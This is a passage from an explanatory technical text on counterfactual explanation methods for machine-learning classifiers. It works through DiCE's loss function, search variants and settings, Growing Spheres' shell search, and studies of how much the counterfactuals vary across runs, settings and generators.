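0.25S − 1 + 1/(1 + S)²

The slope of the loss is zero where (1 + S)³ = 8, so the best total change is S = 1, although 0.70 would be enough. The applicant might therefore be told to cut debt by 0.80 instead of 0.50. An income change of 0.20 with a debt change of 0.80 has the same loss as 0.30 with 0.70 or 0.50 with 0.50, so the search can end at any of them. Only the ratio of λ₂ to λ₁ matters in these comparisons, because the hinge loss is zero in all of them.

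### From a starting point to a finished set

Mothilal and colleagues started each of the k counterfactuals at a random point and used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the features to lower the loss. The search stopped when the loss had settled and the counterfactuals were valid, or after 5,000 steps. The loss can have many local minima, so different starting points may lead to different counterfactuals.

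Gradient descent needs values that can change gradually, and categories can't, so DiCE gives each category its own column with a value between 0 and 1. Partway through the search, a candidate may be 0.6 "bachelor's" and 0.4 "master's". A penalty pushes the columns of each feature to add up to 1, and at the end the software picks the category with the highest value. Rounding can move a candidate back across the decision boundary, so the PyTorch version keeps a valid rounded set from earlier in the search as a backup.

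A last step makes the counterfactuals sparser. For each numerical feature that has changed only slightly, the software moves the value back towards the original as long as the counterfactual still gets the desired decision. A change counts as slight if it is below a threshold computed for that feature, which is the smaller of the MAD and a low percentile of people's distances from the median. If a counterfactual raises income by a lot and cuts debt by a tiny amount that isn't needed, this step removes the debt change. The software handles features one at a time, so if either of two small changes could be removed but not both, the order determines which one remains.

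By default, the PyTorch version of the current package uses fixed starting points instead of the random ones described above. It starts the first counterfactual at the original input, the second 0.01 higher in every column that may vary, the third 0.02 higher, and so on. Without these offsets, the counterfactuals would all receive the same adjustments and never separate.

### What the settings change

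The defaults below are those of the PyTorch version.

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| k | The user must choose | Sets how many counterfactuals the search looks for |
| λ₁, proximity weight | 0.5 | Higher values keep counterfactuals closer to the original |
| λ₂, diversity weight | 1 | Higher values push counterfactuals further apart |
| Feature weights | 1/MAD for numerical features, 1 for categories | A higher weight makes a feature more costly to change |
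| Permitted ranges | The ranges in the training data | Limit the values a feature can take |
| Features allowed to vary | All | Keep every other feature at its original value |
| Sparsity parameter | 0.1 | Higher values let the last step undo larger changes, and 0 turns it off |
| Seed | None | Changes the random draws, where the search uses any |

Changing k can change the counterfactuals themselves as well as their number, because they all share one loss. A request for four may not include the same two that a request for two would have returned. With k = 1 the diversity term disappears, and the search is close to that of Wachter and colleagues.

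The DiCE guide *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* demonstrates some of these settings on a 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma. The model predicts that she earns at most $50,000 a year. Raising λ₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 produced counterfactuals that were closer to her data and less diverse. With a weight of 1 instead of 1/MAD for age and working hours, most of the counterfactuals moved these two features to the ends of their ranges (17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours a week).

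With the usual MAD weights, age has a weight of about 7 and working hours about three times that, so changes to age are penalized less. According to the guide, this may sound odd, since nobody can change their age. The weights reflect how widely people differ in a feature and indicate little about how hard it is to change. In the PyTorch code, switching to another category adds a penalty of 2, because one column changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Getting a doctorate, getting married and changing race therefore each add about the same penalty as ageing by 20 years or working 9 more hours a week.

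The same code also weakens the proximity term when there are many features, because it divides the distance from the original input by the number of columns but doesn't divide the distances between counterfactuals. The census data in the guide have 29 columns once each category has its own column, so a λ₁ of 0.5 has the same effect as a λ₁ of about 0.017 applied to the summed distance. In the example with income and debt, that would raise the preferred total change from 1 to about 5, far more than two features on a 0 to 1 scale allow. The same λ₁ can therefore have quite different effects on datasets with different numbers of columns.

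Restricting the features or their ranges is the most direct way to rule out useless advice. The introductory guide to DiCE also suggests using these restrictions to test whether a feature is sufficient for a decision. The user holds the feature fixed, lets everything else vary and checks whether DiCE finds a counterfactual. Finding one proves that the feature isn't sufficient, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is, because the search tries only some of the possible inputs.

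Mothilal and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 by grid search, trying many combinations and comparing the diversity and proximity of the results. They saw no technical need to use the same values for every input. But because the values can influence the counterfactuals, they thought it seemed problematic to give people explanations made with different values. Using one pair of values for everyone treats applicants alike, but it doesn't determine which pair to use. More diversity generally means less proximity, so a grid search can find the best combination only after someone has decided how much of one to give up for the other.

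Some users may also change a weight without any effect. In the code published in the documentation, DiCE's general method accepts the proximity and diversity weights but doesn't pass them to the PyTorch search or the genetic search described below, so those searches use their own defaults. Someone who tripled λ₁ and got the same counterfactuals could wrongly conclude that the explanation is stable. The TensorFlow versions of DiCE have their own method, which takes the weights directly.

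### The experiments of 2020

Mothilal and colleagues tested the published method on four datasets: Adult-Income (census records), LendingClub (loans), German-Credit, and COMPAS (criminal defendants). For each, they trained a small neural network with a single hidden layer and explained its predictions for 500 random inputs, asking for up to 10 counterfactuals per input.

The researchers compared DiCE with simpler ways of getting several counterfactuals. One ran a search without a diversity term from several random starting points. Another used the DiCE loss with λ₂ = 0. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals flipped the decision and differed from the others in their set, however many the researchers requested. The simpler methods did well when only one was requested, but returned more duplicates or invalid results as the number grew. On COMPAS, which has only five features, none of the simpler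 methods found more than six different counterfactuals for any input.

DiCE's sets were also more diverse. On LendingClub's numerical features, its counterfactuals were on average up to 11 times as far apart as those from the simpler methods, but they were further from the original input. For categorical features, proximity fell by at most about 30%. For numerical features, the last step recovered some of the lost proximity.

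On linear models, DiCE again found more valid and more diverse counterfactuals than the method from *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, which works only for such models. On Adult-Income and LendingClub, DiCE's counterfactuals were also closer to the original input, so a method that produces more diverse counterfactuals than a different kind of search doesn't always produce more distant ones.

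The paper gives four counterfactuals for a 22-year-old white woman from the Adult-Income dataset. The model predicts that she earns at most $50,000, and each counterfactual changes the prediction to more than $50,000. A dash means no change.

| | Hours per week | Education | Occupation | Employment | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | High school | Service | Private | 22 | Single | Female |
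| 1 | – | Master's | – | – | 65 | Married | Male |
| 2 | – | Doctorate | – | Self-employed | 34 | – | – |
| 3 | 33 | – | White-collar | – | 47 | Married | – |
| 4 | 57 | Professional school | – | – | – | Married | – |

Each row changes a different combination of three or four features, and no feature changes in all of them. If the woman saw only the second row, she would conclude that she needs a doctorate, although the third row gets the same prediction with her present education and fewer working hours. Most of these changes are poor advice, though. The first row changes her age to 65 and her sex to male, and three of the four rows change her marital status to married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriages to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more, and they expect users to tell the software which features can't change.

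They also checked the counterfactuals against two rules: nobody can lose a degree, and getting a higher one takes time. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had advanced degrees, about half of the counterfactuals suggested a lower one. The researchers dealt with this by filtering out such results afterwards.

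Another test measured how well a set of counterfactuals conveys the model's behaviour near the input. The researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of human readers. This classifier gives each new case the decision of the most similar example in its training data, which here held only the original input and the counterfactuals. The researchers then used it to predict the model's decisions for nearby cases. With four DiCE counterfactuals on Adult-Income, it scored 0.44 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the explanation method LIME. But counterfactuals from the simpler methods did about as well as DiCE's on every dataset except LendingClub. The results therefore give little support to the idea that diversity itself helps a reader understand the model, and the test did not measure whether it helps real people.

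### Several searches under one name

Gradient descent works only with models whose output changes smoothly with the input, which excludes decision trees and their ensembles. It is also slow. In the package's introductory guide, it took about 94 seconds for one input with a TensorFlow model and 8 or 9 seconds with a PyTorch model, while random search on a tree ensemble took about half a second. DiCE now uses random search by default, so a result reported as coming from "DiCE" may not involve the 2020 loss.

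Random search in DiCE starts by drawing 1,000 random values for each feature and making 1,000 copies of the input. In the first round, it replaces one randomly chosen feature in each copy with one of these values and keeps the copies that get the desired decision. Each later round does the same with another randomly chosen feature in each copy. After at least two rounds, once it has enough valid copies, it picks k of them at random. It doesn't compute the distance to the original or the diversity of the set, so λ₁ and λ₂ have no effect. Starting with few changes favours sparse results, and DiCE's last step can still undo small numerical changes.

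KD-tree search uses a data structure built for fast lookups to find the nearest cases in the training data that the model places in the desired class. The counterfactuals are therefore real people's records, which makes them plausible but can expose private information.

Genetic search starts from the results of a KD-tree lookup and improves them over many rounds. In each round, DiCE keeps the best k candidates and creates others by combining the features of two existing ones, with some random changes. The loss has terms for the decision, proximity and the number of changed features. The user can set a diversity weight, which is 5 by default, but the published code never uses it when computing the loss. The search removes exact duplicates but does nothing else to favor a varied set.

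DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* runs all three searches on the same model and the same person, a 27-year-old single man with a blue-collar job, a school education and a 40-hour week. The model predicts that he is in the lower income group, and each counterfactual changes that prediction to the higher one.

| Search | Counterfactuals returned |
|---|---|
| Random, two requested | Age 39 and professional school; age 85 and an associate degree |
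| Random with seed 9, four requested | An associate degree at age 61, 67, 72 or 87 |
| KD-tree, four requested | Married with an associate degree at age 28; married with a bachelor's at age 26; married with a bachelor's and a sales job; married with an associate degree and a white-collar job |
| Genetic, four requested | The last three from the KD-tree search; married with some college and a professional job |

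In the results of all three searches, the man needs to be better educated. He also needs to be older in the random search results, and married in the genetic and KD-tree results. The genetic search shares three results with the KD-tree search, as expected, because it starts from KD-tree results.

According to the guide, different seeds can produce different sets. Its two random runs also requested different numbers of counterfactuals, so the seed isn't the only difference between them. A comment in the guide gives the default seed as 17, but the published code has no default, so two identical requests can return different answers. Even with a seed set, the answers can differ if only categorical features may vary, because the code doesn't apply the seed to the draw that picks which feature to change.

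Restricting the features also changes which counterfactuals are returned. When the guide allowed only the type of employer, education, occupation and working hours to vary, random search returned two counterfactuals instead of the four requested. Both gave the man a better education, a white-collar job and a working week of more than 70 hours. When the guide limited age to between 22 and 50 and hours to between 40 and 60, random search returned four, but the guide's output shows no change in the prediction for one of them. KD-tree search with slightly different limits, including a minimum age of 30, found no counterfactuals for him.

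Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues compared the three searches more systematically in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They trained XGBoost models on census and credit data and requested five counterfactuals per input. Each search found at least one valid counterfactual for 76% of the people in the census data and for everyone in the credit data. Random search changed the inputs least on both datasets, by their measure of how much a counterfactual changes, where lower is better. On the census data, random search scored 5.4, genetic search 10.8 and KD-tree search 10.9. On the credit data the scores were 1.8, 11.9 and 12.2, in the same order. These can't be plain counts of changed features, because only 8 of the 12 census features could vary.

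The examples also show the searches changing different features. For a 41-year-old man close to the average of the census data, random search mostly raised his capital gains, from about $2,000 to between $19,000 and $75,000. One of its five results shows no change from the original, so it can't be a counterfactual. Genetic search mostly changed his status to husband, with capital gains of about $3,100 and a different age. KD-tree search found no record that met the restrictions.

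### A term for robustness

*DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a fourth term to the loss, meant to favour counterfactuals that stay stable under small disturbances. The method adds a little noise to each counterfactual, converts both versions into lists of yes/no entries, and measures their overlap with the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, whose name is unrelated to DiCE's. The coefficient is twice the number of shared "yes" entries divided by the total number of "yes" entries in both lists. For example, two lists with four "yes" entries each, three of them shared, score 6/8, or 0.75.

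They kept λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 and gave the new term a weight of 0.4 after a grid search between 0 and 1. They then compared the extended version with ordinary DiCE on the same four datasets as the 2020 paper, using three kinds of model on each. Validity rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, for example from 49% to 90% for the TensorFlow model on COMPAS. It fell in the other two, both on German-Credit, where the random forest's validity dropped from 70% to 45%.

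The new term may not have caused the improvement. Measured robustness varied by only about 0.0003 across the grid search, so the weight hardly affected the property it was supposed to control. Ordinary DiCE also did much worse here than in 2020, with validity between 18% and 89% instead of nearly 100%, which suggests that the models or the search settings matter a lot. Because the noise goes into the counterfactual rather than the original input, the new term doesn't test whether two nearly identical applicants would get the same advice.

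## How Growing Spheres searches outward for the boundary and what its settings do

DiCE's gradient search needs the slope of the model's score, and its KD-tree search needs training data. Someone outside the bank may have neither. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a generator designed for this situation. The paper's example is a physician who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing what kind of model it contains or whose records it was trained on. The physician can only enter cases and read the decisions.

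Growing Spheres tries randomly altered cases, first close to the original and then further away, until the model decides differently. It then undoes as many changes as it can and returns a single counterfactual. The features have to be numbers on a common scale.

### A cost that the search never computes

Laugel and colleagues define the best counterfactual x′ for an input x as the one with the lowest cost:

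c(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + γ‖x − x′‖₀

The first term is the Euclidean distance. The second is the number of changed features multiplied by γ (gamma), a weight that sets how much extra distance is acceptable in exchange for changing one fewer feature.

Suppose the applicant who is 4 points short has savings as a third feature. A unit of income is worth 2 points, and a unit of debt repaid or of savings is worth 1. The nearest counterfactual changes all three features and is 1.63 units away, while changing income alone takes 2 units. Adding γ for each feature changed gives totals of 1.93 and 2.1 when γ = 0.1, so changing all three is better. When γ = 1, the totals are 4.63 and 3, so changing income alone is better.

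Growing Spheres doesn't distinguish between these two cases, because γ appears in neither of its steps. The first step searches for a nearby point, and the second starts from that point and reduces the number of changes. Together they only approximate the minimum. Laugel and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, but any other value would have given the same results. Laugel's later doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (2020), replaces the weighted sum with two problems solved in turn, on the grounds that sparsity should not come at the expense of closeness.

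### Shells around the applicant

The first step has two settings, the number of points n and the radius η (eta). It works as follows:

1. Draw n random points in a ball of radius η around the input, and get the model's decision on each.
2. If any of them gets the other decision, halve η and draw n new points. Repeat until none does.
3. Draw n points in the shell just outside the ball, then in the next shell, and so on, until at least one point gets the other decision. Each shell is η thick.
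4. Keep the nearest point that got the other decision.

The halving is there in case the first ball already reaches past the boundary, since there might then be a closer crossing than the ones found.

In the third step of the algorithm printed in 2017, the search mistakenly moves on to the next shell before drawing any points, so it skips the first one. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away and η starts at 1.5. The first ball contains points across the boundary, so η drops to 0.75, and the new ball contains none. The search should then look between 0.75 and 1.5, where the boundary is, but the printed version starts at 1.5. *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018) gives the steps in the right order. In the experiments η was 0.001, so a skipped shell would hardly have mattered.

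The thesis makes shell thickness a separate setting. In its experiments, Laugel used between 200 and 10,000 points per shell and starting radii from 0.1 to 1.5, depending on the dataset, to keep the computing time reasonable.

### How often a random direction crosses the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the applicant, and the search has reached a radius of 1.1D. A point at that radius has crossed the boundary only if its direction is within about 25 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary. With two features, about 14% of directions qualify, so a few dozen draws will almost certainly include one.

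With 10 features the share is about 1 in 19,000, and with 50 it is about 1 in 70 quintillion. A random step in many dimensions is spread across all of them, so very little of it usually goes toward the boundary. With 50 features, we wouldn't expect 10,000 draws at a single radius to include a crossing until the radius is near 2D.

The search does somewhat better than this because it draws points in many shells as it moves outward, and each shell gives it another chance to draw a point across the boundary. The table shows where the expected number of crossings reaches one, with 50 features and 10,000 points per shell.

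| Thickness of each shell | Distance at which one crossing is expected | Model evaluations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1D | 2.0D | 200,000 |
| 0.01D | 1.8D | 1.8 million |
| 0.001D | 1.7D | 17 million |

Drawing ten times as many points per shell has about the same effect as making the shells ten times thinner, and requires the same number of evaluations. Either way, using 85 times as many evaluations brings the counterfactual only about 15% closer to the original input.

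The direction is a bigger problem than the distance. A point that has just crossed the boundary at 2D from the applicant has moved D towards the boundary and about 1.7D sideways, in a random direction. Another seed usually gives a sideways movement almost at right angles to the first, so the two points are about 2.4D apart, which is further than either is from the applicant. Sampling more points or using thinner shells reduces the sideways movement, but a point found 1.7D from the applicant has still moved about 1.4D sideways.

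The settings n and η affect both how far away the counterfactual is and in which direction it lies. Laugel writes in the thesis that the settings influence the results, but that their exact values aren't crucial because the method is so random anyway. That is reasonable for distance, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know which features to change, because the randomness affects that too.

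Bends in a real boundary also make explanations vary. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that you can't determine from a measure of how much explanations vary between neighbouring inputs whether the generator or the boundary is responsible.

### Undoing the small changes

The point found in the first step almost always differs slightly from the original in every feature. The second step makes it sparser by resetting features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and checking the model's decision after each reset. When a reset flips the decision back, the step stops and returns the last version that worked. Checking every combination of resets would find the sparsest version, but with 58 features there are about 288 quadrillion combinations.

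The reasoning behind this order is that a small change probably matters less to the decision. But the sizes of the changes come partly from the random direction. Here are four points that the first step might have found for the applicant who is 4 points short, all about 2.5 units away:

| Income | Debt repaid | Savings | Points gained | What the resets leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | Income |
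| 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | Income and debt |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.1 | Income and savings |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 | All three |

The second and third points are mirror images. In one the draw happened to move debt a lot and savings a little, and in the other it was the reverse, so one applicant hears about debt and the other about savings. The model treats the two features exactly alike. (With only three features and thousands of draws, the search would normally stop much closer to the boundary than this. Overshooting by half the distance is typical of searches with many features.)

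In the last row, the smallest change is to income, which adds 2.4 points. Resetting it leaves 3.1 points, which is too few for approval, so the step stops at this first failure. Resetting savings instead would have left 4.1 points, which is enough, but savings is never tested. The applicant is therefore told to make three changes when two of them would be enough.

Even trying every reset wouldn't guarantee a minimal set of changes, because the step can only keep a change as drawn or remove it. In the last row, neither the income change nor the debt change is enough alone, but a larger increase in income would be. The step also doesn't shrink the changes it keeps, so in the first row it returns 2.4 more units of income, although 2 would be enough.

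How much chance affects the result depends on the model. Suppose there are 50 features, the boundary is at distance D, and the search first crosses it at 2D. If the decision depends on only one feature, that feature has moved by D and each of the others typically by about 0.25D. The resets return all the others to their original values, so every seed gives the same feature. If the decision depends equally on all 50, the part of each change that leads towards the boundary is about 0.14D, while the random part is typically about 0.25D. The largest changes survive the resets, and in this case they are mostly large by chance.

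The two steps also conflict. Laugel proves that if the first step found the exact nearest counterfactual, the second could not reset any features, because a successful reset would produce an even nearer one. The sparsity therefore comes entirely from the first step's overshoot. In an experiment on Boston house prices, with 13 features, Laugel varied n from 10 to 100,000. The average number of successful resets fell as n rose, and levelled off from about 10,000. A more thorough search may thus return a counterfactual that is closer but changes more features. Laugel acknowledges that a better first step would need a different way of making the result sparse.

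### The experiments of 2017

Laugel and colleagues first tested Growing Spheres on articles from the news website Mashable. A random forest used 58 features to predict whether readers had shared an article more than 1,400 times. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.001, 80% of the explanations for 11,893 test articles changed at most 9 features, and none changed more than 17. The explanation for "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", which the model predicted to be unpopular, changed only two features. It added 2,016 shares to the least popular article that the piece referred to, and raised a measure of the popularity of the piece's keywords by 913.

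The 2018 version of the paper reports the same experiment with the same settings, but there 80% of explanations changed at most 10 features and the maximum was 20. Laugel and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from new random draws, a retrained forest or the corrected shell order. They left the influence of the settings to further work.

The other test used 784-pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The explanations changed few pixels, at most 62, but the altered images didn't look like the other digit. A person would probably have taken them for smudged versions of the originals, and some of the changed pixels were far from the digit.

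These figures support the claim that the second step makes explanations sparse. The paper reports one explanation per input, so the figures don't show whether another run would keep the same features.

### Asking the model fewer questions

A company that pays for every use of someone else's model can't afford millions of evaluations. The generator in *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) chooses its points more carefully. After each evaluation, it updates a statistical estimate of where the boundary lies, then tries the point with the largest expected improvement.

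In a comparison on an artificial dataset with two features, ACE needed 14 model evaluations and Growing Spheres needed 501. ACE's counterfactual was slightly further away, at 0.68 against 0.592, but it changed only one feature. Growing Spheres changed the first feature by 0.59 and the second by 0.05. Presumably it had landed so close to the boundary that undoing even this small second change would have crossed back over it, so closeness again conflicted with sparsity.

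The gap in evaluations is much larger on real data. Guerrero and Rojas ran each generator 100 times with different seeds on two cases from a diabetes dataset with eight features. Growing Spheres needed about 28,000 evaluations on average for one case and 69,000 for the other. ACE needed about 70 for each.

Which generator came closer depends on the scale. For those two cases, Growing Spheres had average distances of 5.5 and 13.7 in the data's own units, while ACE had 34.1 and 37.1. Another test covered 100 different cases per dataset and divided each change by the feature's standard deviation. In that test, ACE came closer on average on three of the four datasets with only numerical features, including diabetes. The two tests used different cases, so the scale may not be the only reason the results differ.

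The repeated runs also show roughly how much Growing Spheres' results depend on the seed. The standard deviation of the distance was 16% of the average for the first diabetes case and 41% for one case in a software-defect dataset with 21 features. The tables report only distances, so two runs that came equally close may still have changed different features.

### Counterfactuals that no data support

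A search that doesn't use the training data can return a counterfactual in a region that contains none. A model gives a decision for every possible input, including combinations of values far from any in the training data, and some of those decisions are accidents of training. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly places in the same class, without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket where the model would approve an applicant, but which contains no real applicant whom it was right to approve.

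To find such pockets, they drew many points around an input, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They grouped the points that got the other decision by linking close neighbours, then checked whether each group connected to a training case, widening the search where necessary. In five combinations of dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of the inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

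They then ran three generators on the inputs where this share was at least a quarter. Across the five datasets, 63% to 94% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified. LORE, which favours changing few features over staying close to the input, scored higher on all five. Laugel and colleagues suggest that going further from the input makes it easier to avoid the pockets. Looking for the nearest counterfactual may therefore increase the risk of landing in one. These percentages cover only the most exposed inputs, so the share of justified counterfactuals over all inputs should be higher. The risk also depends on the model, since logistic regression has a straight boundary and therefore no such pockets.

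The 2017 paper had already answered part of this objection by stating that the method is meant to give insight into the classifier, "not the reality it is approximating", even if the resulting examples are absurd. On this view, the smudged digits were useful because they showed that an accurate model hadn't learned what makes an 8 an 8.

This answer is useful to someone testing the model, because its developers should know about any pocket where the bank would approve an applicant for no good reason. It doesn't serve the applicant well, since they want to know what to change and would be relying on a quirk of the model. By 2019 the researchers were making a similar point about their own example of the physician, for whom an explanation not based on real medical cases would be useless or even dangerous. They concluded that generators still seem to need the training data, even though it isn't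 always available.

Some later methods keep the expanding search but guide it with information from the data or the user. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) first trains a second model that compresses cases into short codes and turns codes back into cases. It then draws its shells around the applicant's code, so the results tend to resemble the data. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) replaces the spheres with ellipses that extend further along features the user has named, which makes the search more likely to change those features and leaves less to chance than Growing Spheres does.

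## How much the answer varies with the run, the settings and the generator

Running the generator again, changing its settings or using a different generator can each change the counterfactual an applicant receives. How much the counterfactual appears to vary depends partly on what researchers count as a difference.

### Another run for the same applicant

A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes two ways to measure the consistency of repeated runs. Some researchers count how many runs give identical explanations. Others calculate how similar the runs are, for example by checking how much the features in the explanation vary.

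The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose a generator runs five times for the applicant who is 4 points short. If the MAD is 1 for income and 2 for debt, a change of 2 units in income is the same distance as a change of 4 units in debt, because each is 2 MADs.

| Run | Counterfactual | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 more units of income | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.1 more units of income | 2.10 |
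| 3 | 2.2 more units of income | 2.20 |
| 4 | 4.1 units of debt repaid | 2.05 |
| 5 | 4.3 units of debt repaid | 2.15 |

No two runs are identical, so this generator is never consistent by the strictest measure. In 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs, both runs change the same feature. The distance hardly varies, so a study that reported only distances would make the generator look very reliable, even though the applicant is told about income in some runs and debt in others. Guerrero and Rojas's repeated runs of Growing Spheres have this limitation, because only distances were reported.

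An indirect estimate for DiCE comes from an experiment on how noise in the data affects counterfactuals. Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, trained classifiers on artificial data and generated counterfactuals. They then added noise to the data, retrained the classifiers, generated new counterfactuals for the same cases, and measured how far each one had moved from the original. On their scale, 0 means that the counterfactual did not move, and 1 means that it moved as far as the original counterfactual is from a case whose features are all zero.

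In a dataset with two features, the median movement of a logistic regression's explanations under low noise was 0.00 with an exact optimiser and with NICE, a generator that starts from the nearest training case with the desired decision. With DiCE it was 0.82. Most explanations from the other two methods stayed almost the same, so the model can hardly have changed, and nearly all of this movement must come from DiCE itself. (Christodoulou and Sun used its random search because the gradient search didn't work in their software.) At high noise DiCE's median was 1.05, so most of the movement that one might blame on noisy data was already there with hardly any noise. The figures don't show how often DiCE switched from one feature to the other.

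Fixing the seed makes repeated runs identical. Ignatiev and colleagues calculated DiCE's seed from the case number and the target class, so anyone can reproduce their results, but a different formula for the seed would have produced other counterfactuals. A perfect consistency score with a fixed seed therefore doesn't mean that the counterfactual returned is the only one, or even a typical one.

Stefanowski uses "stability" for a related property, that similar cases get the same explanation. Slack and colleagues (2021) showed that small changes to the input can make counterfactual explanations unstable. The generator isn't always the cause, because the nearest counterfactual can switch to another feature even when the search is exact, as it did for the two applicants whose debts differed by 0.2 units.

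### Another setting on the same generator

Some papers that present a new generator also test its settings. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026) present a generator that searches for combinations of features that occur together in real patients. It scores each candidate on validity, proximity and sparsity, using weights that add up to 1. When they tried 14 combinations of weights on 15 cases, every counterfactual was valid, and the average number of changed features ranged from 1.8 to 2.5.

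Oddly, the generator changed the fewest features when the weight on sparsity was low. The reason may be a final step after the search, which ignores the weights and undoes changes one at a time as long as the decision stays flipped. In a separate test on 60 cases, switching off both this step and the sparsity weight raised the average number of changed features from 2.4 to 5.1.

These figures are weak evidence. With 15 cases, some of the variation between 1.8 and 2.5 could be due to chance. The paper also gives the number of patients as both 312 and 500, and the number of features as both 180 and 62.

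*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) reports larger effects from settings. Its generator, CROCE, is designed to produce counterfactuals that remain valid if the bank retrains its model. The main setting is a target for the average probability that a group of retrained models assigns to the desired decision. A higher target pushes the counterfactual further past the boundary. For a neural network on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, raising the target from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the average L1 distance by almost half, from 2.195 to 3.245. On an artificial dataset with two features, the same change left the distance at 0.405.

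A second setting controls how much weight plausibility gets. With the main setting at 0.7, raising this weight from 1 to 20 increased the average distance on HELOC from 1.62 to 2.53, a rise of similar size.

Kostrzewa and colleagues also ran an older generator, RobX, which starts from a Growing Spheres result and moves it to where the model's predictions are more stable. A threshold sets how stable they must be. The researchers first found the threshold values at which RobX returned a valid counterfactual for every case in a trial sample. At the lowest of these values the average distance on HELOC was 1.39, and at the highest it was 3.35. Two banks with the same model and generator could therefore ask for very different amounts of change, and both would have a technical reason for their threshold.

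Tests like these measure average quality and rarely show whether the same features change each time, which an applicant would notice. Two settings can both change 2.0 features on average even if applicants are all advised to earn more and repay debt under one, and to save and change jobs under the other. Detecting this would require comparing the explanations case by case, as some researchers have done for different generators.

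### Ten generators and one woman's income

The largest comparison so far in this literature is *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* by Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023). They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets with two possible outcomes. For each model, they explained 200 cases with ten counterfactual generators and two other methods, SHAP and Anchors, which produced 192,000 explanations in total. Anchors gives a rule naming the feature values that hold a prediction in place. SHAP ranks all features, and they counted only the top seven.

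The ten generators are DiCE, GeCo, SEDC, CFproto, CBR, WIT and four versions of NICE. NICE (none) returns an unchanged copy of the nearest training case with the other decision. The other three copy only some of that case's values into the original input, and aim for proximity (prox), sparsity (spars) or plausibility (plaus). The study did not include Growing Spheres or the method of Wachter and colleagues.

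One example comes from the Adult census data, which has 14 features. A 26-year-old widow has a craft job in local government, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. Her record also includes a "census weight", the number of people it represents. The generators changed the following features to reverse the prediction.

| Generator | Number changed | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
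| CFproto | 10 | Employer, relationship, sex, age, two education entries, occupation, hours, country, census weight |
| WIT | 7 | Marital status, relationship, race, age, occupation, country, census weight |
| SEDC | 6 | Marital status, relationship, sex, age, two education entries |
| NICE (none), NICE (plaus) | 6 | Race, age, capital gain, hours, country, census weight |
| GeCo | 5 | Marital status, race, age, country, census weight |
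| DiCE | 2 | Age, capital gain |
| NICE (prox), NICE (spars) | 1 | Capital gain |
| CBR | – | No counterfactual found |

All these altered cases get the other prediction, so none of the explanations is false, but they would give the woman very different ideas of why the model classified her as it did. Four of the nine results change her race and two change her sex. Three change only her age and finances, so a lender that wanted to avoid discussing race could show her one of those.

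Even when two generators change the same feature, they change it by different amounts. NICE (prox) changes only her capital gain, setting it to $8,614. DiCE sets her capital gain to $28,533 and adds 24 years to her age. GeCo subtracts nine years from her age and raises her census weight from 195,693 to 195,695.

### Three ways to measure disagreement

Studies of SHAP and similar methods often compare how two methods rank the features. That doesn't work for counterfactuals, which don't rank features and vary in length, so Brughmans and colleagues defined measures of their own. *Feature exclusion* is the share of all features that at least one explanation leaves out. Someone with a free choice of generator could keep any of these out of sight. *Feature span* is the share of all features that at least one explanation includes. *Feature disagreement* compares two generators, A and B. If E_A and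 E_B are the sets of features they change, the disagreement of A with B is

|E_A \ E_B| / |E_A|

or the share of A's changed features that B leaves alone.

In the example, CFproto changes 10 of the 14 features and WIT changes 7, and 5 of these are the same. Together they change 12 features, so the span is 85.7%. WIT leaves alone 5 of the 10 features that CFproto changes, so CFproto's disagreement with WIT is 50%. CFproto leaves alone 2 of the 7 that WIT changes, so WIT's disagreement with CFproto is about 29%. The exclusion is 9/14, or 64.3%, because every feature except the 5 shared ones can be avoided by choosing between the two explanations. Brughmans and colleagues give 57.1%, which doesn't match the number of shared features they report. With all the generators available, the exclusion is 100%, and the span is 92.9% because only capital loss never changes.

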